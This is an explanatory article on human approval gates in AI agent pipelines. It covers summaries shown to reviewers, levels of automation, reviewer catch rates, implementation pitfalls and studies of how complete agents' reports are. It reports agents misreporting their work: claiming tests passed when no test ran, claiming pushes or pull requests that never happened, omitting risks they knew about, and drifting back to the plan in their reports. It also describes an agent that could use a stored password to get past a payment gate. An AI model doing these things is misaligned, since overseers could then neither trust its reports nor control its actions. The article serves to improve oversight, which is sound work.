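# Human approval gates in AI agent pipelines: decision summaries, full logs and what review catches

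## What an approval gate is and what the reviewer is shown

An approval gate is a point at which an automated process stops until a person decides whether it may continue. Engineers build these gates into the software that runs AI agents. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files, query a database or use a web browser. Each action, with its inputs and result, is a tool call. A chatbot gives one output per request, but an agent may make thousands of tool calls before anybody looks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the material arrives faster than users can meaningfully review it. The person at the gate, the reviewer, therefore often gets something much shorter than the full record.

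In this example, the numbers are invented but the setup is realistic. A company has an agent check 400 supplier invoices against its purchase orders and delivery notes. The agent makes 2,000 tool calls, and then the pipeline stops for review. The reviewer sees 12 invoices, ranked from most to least suspicious, each with a line of reasons. Below them is the question "Hold these 12 and pay the rest?" It is easy to overlook that a "yes" settles all 400 invoices, including 388 that are not on the screen.

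### Log, trace and self-report

The software that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, keeps a log of the input and result of each tool call. The agent chooses the inputs, so the log contains plenty of text that the model wrote, such as search queries and code. But each entry records a call that took place, and the result comes from the tool. A log can still mislead, for example if a tool returned an outdated price list. It does not include the agent's opinion of how the work went.

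That opinion is in the self-report, the agent's account of what it did, such as "I matched all 400 invoices against their purchase orders." A self-report includes only some of what is in the log, and what it includes may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues collect research on agents misrepresenting the outputs of their tools, giving reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions, and writing reports that conceal failures.

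*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for the information an interface gives about a run: the planned steps, text descriptions of the actions and the motives for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations and screenshots. Many people use the word as if it meant the log, but much of a trace is text the agent wrote. A reviewer who scrolls through one may think she is checking the agent's account against the record when she is largely checking it against more of the same account.

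In their first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser under a person's supervision. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza into a restaurant's online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The text record on the screen listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. The interface showed a live view of the browser beside the text, so the evidence that the record was wrong was on the same screen. This single case doesn't show how often this happens.

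A decision summary is the short package a reviewer gets at a gate, containing a ranked list, the reasons for it and a question to answer. In the invoice case the agent writes all of it, so the reviewer is asked to approve the agent's work based on the agent's own account. Common design advice also has reviewers rely on that account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a gate display the action, the agent's own reasoning for it, what will change and how to undo it.

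A package can hold other things. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, defines a review bundle as a tuple:

R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

Here Δ is the proposed change, Pre is the set of conditions that must hold beforehand, and Checks are the required validations, such as a trial in an isolated copy of the system. Canary is a plan for trying the change on a small part of the network first, Rollback is a plan for when and how to reverse it, and Ptrs(E) are pointers to the evidence in the trace. Unlike the invoice screen, this bundle includes validations that do not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work and pointers that let a doubtful reviewer check the evidence. The survey cautions that such a bundle does not guarantee good approvals.

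### Four kinds of gate

Approval gates come at different points in a pipeline, so reviewers have different material to look at. The descriptions below explain how systems are designed and are not evidence that reviewers catch anything at the gates.

**Approval of a plan** comes before the agent acts. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and runs them on an instrument. The agent presents a card with the samples it may touch, the objective, the injection budget and the method. The operator approves the card once, and the loop then runs without further sign-off while software checks every submission against the approved limits. The agent derives the objective from the operator's message, so the operator is also approving the agent's interpretation of her request.

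**A permission prompt** requests approval for a single tool call and is the smallest and most frequent kind of gate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes it as the fallback for actions that match neither the deny rules, which block an action, nor the allow rules, which let it through. The reviewer sees one command and must guess how it fits into the rest of the task. When there are too many prompts, users click "approve" by reflex, a habit known in the literature as approval fatigue.

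**A fixed checkpoint** sits between two stages and stops the pipeline regardless of how well the agent has done. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a workflow for developing economic theory, has six of these unconditional reviews. At one of them, the pipeline waits for the researcher to choose an equilibrium concept, the rule by which the model's actors settle on their behaviour. The workflow also has nine quality gates, which pause the run only when the verdict is bad. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls conditional stops like these, which depend on a risk signal, "escalation triggers". The invoice question is a fixed checkpoint between checking and paying.

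**Review of the finished result** comes last. In the *A-SAW* (2026) workflow, an agent drafts software architecture documents, and each draft arrives as a merge request, a proposed change to a shared collection of files. Magentic-UI also presents a final answer with a summary of the process, in addition to its plan review and its prompts before irreversible actions.

A reviewer who rejects a plan prevents every action in it, but she has only the plan to judge. Reviewing the finished result gives her the most evidence, but by then she can't prevent any effects the agent has already had on the outside world. The invoice checkpoint looks well placed on both counts, since it comes after all the checking and before any money moves.

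A dialogue box alone does not make any of the four a gate. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific manuscripts, distinguishes between a decision that is required for the process to continue and an optional comment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an approval step may record only that someone clicked, when the click could not change the action that followed.

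### Levels and stages of automation

The question of how much to leave to the person is older than language models. In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine does the work over short periods, and a human sets its goals, watches and steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied this arrangement for remotely operated undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and proposed what became known as levels of automation. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were responding to the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't, and never intended the levels as guidance for design.

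The ten-level version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) fits the invoice run quite well. The right-hand column is an invented example of how it applies.

| Level | What the computer does | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The reviewer checks 400 invoices herself |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every invoice with "pay", "hold" and "query" |
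| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The agent offers three possible hold lists |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent offers one hold list |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | "Hold these 12 and pay the rest?" |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto | The agent pays at five o'clock unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The agent pays and sends a report |
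| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The agent pays, and reports on request |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it so decides | The agent pays, and chooses whether to report |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | The agent pays |

An approval gate is level 5, which means the pipeline waits if the reviewer doesn't respond, whereas a level 6 pipeline would go ahead.

But the scale measures only who decides. A reviewer who has read all 400 invoices before the approval request appears and one who has read only the 12 lines on the screen are both at level 5. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing the work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree.

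The person has only a small share of the work across these stages of the invoice run. The agent acquires the information by deciding which orders and delivery notes to open. It also does the analysis, comparing the amounts and using the differences to rank the invoices by suspicion. The National Research Council describes both operations for air traffic. Filtering selects items for the operator to view and, in its total form, suppresses the rest, as happened to the 388. A transformation converts raw data into a more usable form, such as a priority score. The agent also does most of the selection, because it cuts the list off after the twelfth invoice and proposes "hold" when it might have proposed "telephone the supplier". Payment is automatic too. The reviewer only consents to a choice that is nearly complete when it reaches her.

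Nobody is going to read 2,000 tool calls before each payment run, and a good filter may leave the reviewer more time for the invoices that need thought. Ben Shneiderman, in a text on the STS Roundtable site, objects to one-dimensional levels of automation because they represent only situations in which more automation must mean less human control. The National Research Council, writing about aircraft clearances, advised keeping the selection of actions at lower levels of automation where uncertainty and risk are high. Applied to invoices, this advice would favour giving the reviewer a choice of options for each doubtful supplier over asking a single yes-or-no question about the batch.

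### Catch rate and false refusal rate

Assessing whether a reviewer at such a gate helps requires two measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer refuses or corrects. The false refusal rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer refuses.

Suppose the agent has sorted 390 of the 400 invoices correctly (these numbers are also invented). Its ten mistakes are eight faulty invoices in the payment pile and two sound invoices on the hold list. Here is how four reviewers would score.

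| Reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 of 10 | 0 of 390 | 97.5% |
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 390 of 390 | 2.5% |
| Checks the 12 on the list perfectly, and nothing else | 2 of 10 | 0 of 390 | 98% |
| Checks both piles, with some mistakes | 8 of 10 | 20 of 390 | 94.5% |

The reviewer who approves everything is right on every sound item but catches no errors. Because wrong items are rare, her overall accuracy is still high, and she even scores higher on it than the colleague who found eight of the ten errors. The catch rate alone is also misleading, because a reviewer who refuses everything gets full marks. In the third row, eight of the ten errors are in invoices that the summary left out, so even a diligent reviewer who works from the list can catch at most two, unless she rejects the whole batch. *Keeping an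 Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates the two conditions that apply here, that the cues are accessible to the overseer and that she is able to detect them.

That framework describes monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory gives a standard way to combine the two rates. Write z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes about 0.84). Then

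d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = ½ [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The quantity d′ measures how well a reviewer tells wrong items from sound ones. Someone who refuses 30% of items at random catches 30% of the errors and has a d′ of zero. The quantity c measures the reviewer's overall leaning towards accepting or refusing, and is negative when she tends to accept. The reviewer who checked both piles has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about −0.4, so she tells wrong items from sound ones well and leans towards accepting.

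A tendency to approve can be reasonable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a tendency to accept it improves their results when the AI is more accurate than they are. But that model scores accuracy, and at a gate, wrongly holding an action and wrongly approving one rarely do equal harm. Holding a valid invoice delays payment and annoys the supplier, while paying a fraudulent one may lose the money permanently. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two hypothetical forensic analysts whose decision-support systems have led them to different decision strategies, a difference that comparing their accuracy alone would not reveal because their outcomes look identical.

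### What a gate is for

Catching errors is the purpose that people usually have in mind, and there are two others. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several traditions that have run together. From aviation comes the operator who must prevent unintended harm, from the debate on autonomous weapons the person who must authorise a consequential act. (Machine learning contributed a further role, the user whose responses become training data.)

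A gate can also let a person state a preference. When *pAI-Econ-claude* stops for the researcher to choose an equilibrium concept, there may be no mistake to find, because several concepts may be defensible. Similarly, the invoice reviewer may take a small supplier off the hold list because she would rather pay a family firm on time, even though the agent was right about a three-euro discrepancy.

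The remaining purpose is to assign responsibility. In *A-SAW*, a document that no human expert has reviewed bears the name of the agent that generated it. In production use, a practitioner's name replaces the agent's, and the signature transfers responsibility. A gate can serve this purpose even when it fails at the others. A reviewer who clicks "yes" on the payment run without reading it has caught no error and expressed no considered preference, but the run now has her name on it.

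Catch rate and false refusal rate measure only how well reviewers catch errors, and both require a settled definition of an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their participants often changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working. To score the runs, the researchers had to adjust the criteria to match each participant's changes.

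## Where the pipeline stops and how an approval takes effect

A reviewer's refusal prevents harm only if the software holds the action until she answers and then carries out her decision. Engineers rarely build this part from scratch. Cloudflare's platform for agents includes approval functions, as do LangChain's LangGraph, a library for writing a pipeline as a graph of steps called nodes, and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for running agents that call tools. All three follow much the same sequence: a rule triggers the gate, the software saves the state of the run and sends a request, and the pipeline waits until an answer arrives and the run resumes.

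### From the trigger to the resumed run

In the Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition. The software checks this rule before each call to the tool runs, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. In LangGraph and Cloudflare's workflows, the developer writes the pause into the program itself. None of these gates depends on the agent choosing to ask for approval.

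Agents don't reliably act on harm they can recognise, so the simpler approach of instructing them to ask whenever an action looks harmful can fail. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where confirming an item would do harm. The researchers also showed each model the same screen and asked it to answer STOP or PROCEED. Across five model configurations, the agent confirmed the harmful item in 16% to 68% of the tasks where the model answered STOP.

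Once the rule applies, the software saves the state of the run, including the results so far and the action awaiting a decision, so no process has to keep running until the reviewer responds. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives "months or years" as the typical wait for a workflow approval. The saved state includes any data the application attached to the run, and OpenAI advises developers to keep passwords and other secrets out of that data. If engineers change the agent while a request is pending, the old state may not work with the new code. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and resuming with the matching version.

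The request that goes to the reviewer names the tool and its inputs, and Cloudflare advises showing all of them. The answer then goes back into the saved run, which continues. In pseudocode, a gate before the invoice payment could look like this:

```
action = { tool: "pay", request_number: 8841,
           invoices: supplier, amount and bank account for each of the 388 }

when rule_requires_approval(action):
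    save(run_state, action)
    send_to_reviewer(action, "Hold these 12 and pay the rest?")
    answer = wait_for_answer(limit: 2 days)

    if answer is missing or "reject":   stop and pay nothing
    if answer contains edits:           start again with the edited action
    if fingerprint(action as it is now) differs from answer.fingerprint:

start again with the current action

    payment_service.pay(action, answer)   # only this service can reach the bank
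```

Most of these lines deal with things that go wrong.

### When nobody answers

A LangGraph pipeline waits indefinitely for approval. This is safe for a payment run, though suppliers may be paid late, but it is much less suitable for an agent that needs permission to disconnect a hacked server. Cloudflare lets the developer set a time limit, after which the program can pass the request to a manager or reject it. One of Cloudflare's examples sets the limit at seven days, and another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request after twenty-four.

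In its advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that the system "fail closed" when a review times out, so silence counts as a refusal. If silence counted as approval, the gate would be at level 6 on the automation scale rather than level 5.

A developer can end up with that default by accident. Cloudflare's timeout example treats an empty result as an expired wait and stops with an error. Its basic example doesn't check for an empty result, so if the wait ended with one, the program would go on to process the expense.

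In LangGraph, ordinary error-handling code can disable the approval gate. The library pauses a run by raising an exception, the signal a program uses to report that it can't continue normally. Programmers often write code that catches every exception so that a small fault doesn't bring everything down. If such code surrounds the gate, it also catches the pause, and the pipeline doesn't stop. LangChain tells developers not to do this, but the reviewer's interface wouldn't reveal the mistake, because no request would reach her.

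### More than yes or no

A reviewer who can only answer yes or no and spots one wrong amount among 388 payments must either stop all of them or let the error through. LangGraph also lets her edit a call's inputs before it runs, and a developer can define a form for her answer and have the software check it, for example to confirm that an amount is a number. In the Agents SDK, a rejection can include a message to the model, so the agent can consider the reason in its next attempt.

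People use such options. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 124 participants working with an agent for everyday errands could approve each proposed action, comment on it or specify a different one. They specified their own action 445 times, compared with 91 comments made before an action ran. These counts don't measure whether the participants' actions were better than the agent's.

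Richer answers are also easier for the software to mix up. When one LangGraph node contains several questions, the library matches answers to them by order. If the program skips the first question when it resumes, the first answer goes to the second question, and a "yes" to paying a supplier could become a "yes" to deleting the supplier's record. LangChain therefore tells developers to keep the questions in a fixed order.

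For some tools in the Agents SDK, a developer can supply a function that approves or rejects a call immediately, so the run continues without pausing for a person to decide. This can be a sensible way to handle routine calls, but "approved" in the record then means only that the function returned "true".

### Actions that run twice

When a LangGraph run resumes, it restarts the node that contains the pause rather than continuing from the line where it stopped, so everything in that node before the pause happens again. If the node e-mails a supplier and then asks for approval, the supplier gets two e-mails. LangChain advises developers to put such effects after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. For example, a node can safely repeat setting an invoice's status to "held", but repeating the addition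 of a late fee would charge the fee twice.

An approved action can also run twice. If the payment goes out and the program crashes before recording it, a retry pays again. The request number in the pseudocode lets the payment service refuse a request it has already handled.

In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the agent writes a small program that calls the tools. Code Mode also restarts this program after an approval, but it takes the results of completed calls from a stored log, so it runs only the approved call and whatever follows it.

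### Approval for one exact action

Suppose the reviewer approves the payments on Monday and they go out on Wednesday. The payments may no longer be the ones she approved.

One cause is the restart just described. If the same LangGraph node has the model draft the payment list and then asks for approval, the model drafts the list again after she says yes. Language models don't always produce the same output twice, so the new list may differ from the one she approved, but the stored "yes" still applies to it.

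The remedy is to make each approval valid for one action with one set of inputs. According to OpenAI's guide to the Python version of its Agents SDK, an approval covers only the call with a particular identifier. Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, the documentation of another agent library, describes a restart function that runs an interrupted tool with its original input. A developer can also compute a cryptographic hash of the action, a short string calculated from the data that changes if even one digit of a bank account number changes. The software stores the hash of what the reviewer saw with her answer, hashes the action again just before execution, and asks her again if the two hashes differ.

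A fingerprint can only reveal changes to the data it was computed from. If the action is "pay batch 17" and the batch is a list in a database, someone can add an invoice to the batch without changing the action. The action in the pseudocode therefore contains every supplier, amount and account.

Convenience features can let one approval cover actions the reviewer hasn't seen. The Agents SDK has an "always approve" option that covers every call to the same tool for the rest of the run, whatever its inputs. When an agent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, one request can cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. If the interface displays only the first action, the reviewer approves the rest without seeing them.

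The facts behind an action can change even if the action stays the same. By Wednesday a supplier may have cancelled an invoice. *EnvOS* (2026) tested a similar case, in which a record changed without notice before Claude Opus 5, working through web forms, committed to it. The agent succeeded in all ten runs when the form's review step showed the live record again, and failed in all ten when it didn't. No person took part in this test, but a human reviewer who sees only a stored copy has no better chance of noticing the change. LangChain advises that programs reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before they act. If something relevant has changed, the reviewer needs a new request.

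### Withheld credentials

None of this helps if the agent can pay by another route. Suppose the bank password is in a file on the machine where the agent runs its commands. The agent could write a few lines of code that log in to the bank directly, bypassing the gate on the payment tool. It might do this without any bad intent, for example if it treats the tool's "waiting for approval" response as a fault and looks for a way round it.

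The agent should therefore not have the password. A separate service holds it and makes a payment only when it has a valid approval for exactly that payment. OpenAI's advice for cybersecurity agents includes limits on files, network access and identity that don't depend on the review. hoop.dev sells a gateway between the agent and the system it calls, which holds any request that matches a rule until an approver agrees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) draws on research that treats delegated authority as scoped, auditable and revocable. Under that approach, permission to check invoices in the invoice run wouldn't include permission to pay them.

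LangChain describes a setup in which an external system handles both the approval and the execution. The LangGraph run submits a job to that system and pauses. When the run resumes, it takes the incoming answer only as a sign that the operator is back and checks the external system to see whether she approved, so a forged or garbled "yes" inside the run has no effect.

The agent must also have no access to the approval function. In Cloudflare's sample code, whoever calls that function supplies the approver's name, and the sample interface passes the word "admin". A real system has to take the name from a login that the agent can't use.

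### Choosing which actions to stop

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) says that choosing which actions to stop is harder than building the gate, because a reviewer tired by too many requests can make the system less safe. Designers mostly choose based on whether anyone can undo an action and how much damage it could do. For the invoice agent, these criteria could give the following rules.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
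|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Adding a note to an invoice: no gate | Sending a supplier a routine query: no gate, or an automatic check |
| **High stakes** | Marking 388 invoices as ready to pay: one gate for the batch | Paying them, or deleting the ledger: a gate every time |

Steps that only read data usually need no stop, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes, but reading a confidential file can matter a good deal if the agent can also send e-mail. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends stopping for ambiguous steps and steps outside the agent's ordinary scope, as well as irreversible ones. It also recommends assigning explicit forms of oversight, which can differ, to money transfers, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outgoing messages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather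 than control".

Irreversible commands seem to be rare in coding work. SWE-chat is a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that 1,148 of the collection's 355,942 tool calls, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands. The pattern covered forced pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history), hard resets (which discard unsaved changes) and recursive deletes (which remove a folder and its contents). That is about one match for every five sessions, so a gate on these commands alone would rarely interrupt developers.

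But the figure counts every match, harmful or not, and many recursive deletes only clear away temporary files. The more serious problem is that pattern matching misses any harmful action that isn't on the list. An agent can empty a database through a script with a harmless-sounding name, overwrite a file with its ordinary editing tool, or post a customer list to a public website, all without a forced push, a hard reset or a recursive delete. A toy example in OpenAI's documentation has the same weakness, because it requires approval for an e-mail only if the subject line contains "spam". Withholding credentials is a useful second safeguard because it also blocks actions that nobody thought to list.

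### Involving people in planning or in execution

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversaw agents at four points: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Data & Society (2026) argues that turning a goal into a plan and turning the plan into actions each create their own failures. If so, approving a plan can't protect against mistakes in carrying it out.

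He and colleagues tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan for a task and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Each participant worked on six tasks. The agent's plan was flawed in three and correct in the other three. The table shows the share of participants whose task ended with a correct result.

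| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
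| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages hardly differ, and He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from involving people at either stage, but the results varied by task. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one. Participants who could edit the plan sometimes split the step. Those who could only approve actions never got a correct result, presumably because a missing transaction doesn't produce an approval request. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the instructions, and only people who saw the individual actions had a chance to correct it. In the alarm task, the agent's plan was already right, and letting people edit it made the results worse.

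Participants also put a lot of trust in bad plans. Of those who couldn't edit the currency plan, between 80% and 89% said they trusted it to give a correct outcome, but it did so for none of them. The study's measure of misplaced trust is a bit strict in other cases, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as an error. The flawed credit card plan still led to the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs.

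The model was far weaker than 2026 models, no real money was at stake, and six errands are a small sample. The researchers also excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing may do slightly more harm than the table shows.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on the live web, in which 48 participants supervised agents under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. Strategy had a more reliable effect on how often participants faced a problematic action than on their ability to correct one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred.

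In terms of the invoice reviewer example, planning reduced the number of errors that reached her without raising her catch rate to match. That reduction is useful, but if a company has few incidents after introducing plan approval, it still knows little about whether its reviewers would stop the next bad action. Interviews with the participants suggest one reason they might not, which is that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that their judgement was needed.

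## What is lost when a log becomes a summary

A reviewer can tell that an action needs her judgement only if something on her screen gives her a reason to think so. A summary leaves out part of the log, however well it is worded. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, argues that because a summary discards information, two different histories can produce the same summary. If a question has a different answer in each history, the summary can't answer it.

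Suppose the invoice agent opens the delivery notes for all 400 invoices in one run, but skips 50 of them in another because a server is down. Both runs can produce a summary with the same 12 invoices, the same reasons and the same question, so the reviewer can't tell from the screen which run she is approving. The summary would show the skipped notes only if its author had foreseen that she might want to know about them.

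The summary can come from the agent that did the work, another model that reads the log, or fixed code that copies chosen fields out of the log.

| Author | What it can leave out | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Most steps, including failed attempts and skipped checks | Claims results it never checked, or steps it planned and didn't take |
| Another model | Whatever it takes to be unimportant | Misreads the log, credits the agent too readily, adds reasoning of its own |
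| Fixed code | Everything outside the fields its programmer chose | Puts a wrong label on a correctly copied entry |

### How much of its work the agent reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same 5,851 SWE-chat sessions in which they counted irreversible commands. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message to the developer, which they treated as its report. Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so they sorted the steps in all three records into six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and helper agents) and OTHER. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

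An invented run with six actions shows how the measures work.

| Record | Contents | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the invoices, look up the suppliers' bank details online, run the matching script, write the hold list | READ, NETWORK, EXECUTE, WRITE |
| Log | Read the invoices, read the orders, run the matching script, correct the script, run it again, write the hold list | READ, READ, EXECUTE, WRITE, EXECUTE, WRITE |
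| Report | "I read the invoices, looked up the bank details and wrote the hold list." | READ, NETWORK, WRITE |

The agent never looked up the bank details, although it planned to and claimed that it had.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

Two of the claims each match a logged action, and the claim about bank details matches none. Omission is therefore 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Across the 5,115 real sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

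Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. The researchers gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared the count of each type with the log. They scored the list with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of logged actions the list covers. From the toy report, a reader would list one READ, one NETWORK and one WRITE. Two of these three match the log, which has six actions, so F1 is 0.44. The mean F1 in the real sessions was 0.202.

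Both results sound worse than they are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. A claim such as "I read all thirty test files" would count as one action, with 29 left out. A report with four claims can therefore cover at most four of 59 actions, so its omission can't fall below 0.93, and the study's median was 0.949. Length limits recoverability in much the same way. Four correct types against a log of 59 actions give an F1 of only 0.13, and the study's median was 0.143. By this way of counting, a typical report did about as well as its length allowed.

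Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that no report can list everything, so their figures mostly measure how short the reports are and don't show whether the missing actions mattered. An unusually thin report was also a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code, since the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

All of these sessions come from coding. The researchers looked for a second collection from other kinds of work, but one candidate recorded the agents' clicks without their prose, and they didn't get to process the other. An agent that does other work, such as handling invoices, may omit a different share.

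### Reports that drift back to the plan

In the toy run, the false claim about bank details repeats a step from the plan. To find out whether real reports do this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first measured how far each agent departed from its plan. They used the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that two records contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

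divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (number of planned steps)

The toy log contains three of the four planned steps in order (READ, EXECUTE, WRITE), so divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. A further measure, repair, compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / (number of claims) − LCS(report, log) / (number of claims)

All three toy claims fit the plan and two fit the log, which gives 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened.

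Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly zero and repair was positive in 38.7%, so reports in general didn't lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation rho = 0.55). Reports drifted from the log towards the plan mainly when the agent had departed from the plan, so the researchers call repair conditional. A report that closely resembles the approved plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent carried the plan out.

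Part of the correlation comes from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so it also contains any series of steps that the report shares with the plan, and repair can't be above zero. The median repair became positive when divergence was high, which the formulas don't require. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the relationship. However, a hand check found that 33 of the 171 plan steps the model had extracted weren't in the agent's text. The direction of the effect is credible, but 0.55 probably overstates its strength.

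### Whether the missing parts matter

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a reader can learn from a report. They had an agent repair faults from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems with hidden tests, and examined each run at four points. A model extracted facts from the full record, such as a failed attempt or a remaining risk, turned them into questions, and then tried to answer the same questions from different material. The main sample had 37 tasks and 4,799 questions.

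| Material | Score, with half marks for partial answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers questioned them directly, so they had the information but left it out of their reports. In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent found that under certain settings, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device. Its progress reports didn't convey this, and a reviewer who didn't already know about the problem would have been unlikely to ask about it.

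The losses included important information. Two models independently labelled a sample of questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both labelled relevant, the score was 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. There was also a gap of 35 points at the end of runs whose repairs had passed the hidden tests.

Reports mentioned most of the information that readers couldn't recover, but in too little detail. Two human annotators judged that 55% and 59% of the lost information was mentioned too briefly, and that 42% and 34% wasn't mentioned at all. One report, for example, mentioned a test with a fake database program but not which scripts the agent had written for it or what each one did. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact to such reports didn't improve scores, but adding evidence from the record raised them 19 points above the bare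 mention. A rule that every summary must mention testing would therefore achieve little if the agent could satisfy it by writing "tested with a fake client".

This experiment is biased too, because its questions came from the full record, which favours anyone who reads it. Models rather than supervisors also decided what was relevant, and a real reviewer might not need to know the name of a script. But the gap was still 37 points on a small set of questions that didn't depend on literal details such as names, so those details seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

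### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

Reports can also be wrong about what they include. Of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's reports, 63% were about actions, 32% were about outcomes and 5% were about things the agent had not done. "I edited the configuration file" is a claim about an action, and a reader can check it by looking for the edit in the log. "The bug is fixed" is a claim about an outcome. To check it, a reader has to find an action that tested the repair, and there may be none. The researchers compared a sample of claims with the logs by hand, and some of their cases follow.

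| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches through test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands inspecting an automated build, but none creating a pull request (a proposed code change) | Unsupported |
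| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

The study's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported comes from a model that agreed poorly with hand coding. When the researchers coded 99 claims by hand, they found support for 36% of them, while the model had found support for 67%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected, and made the opposite mistake seven times.

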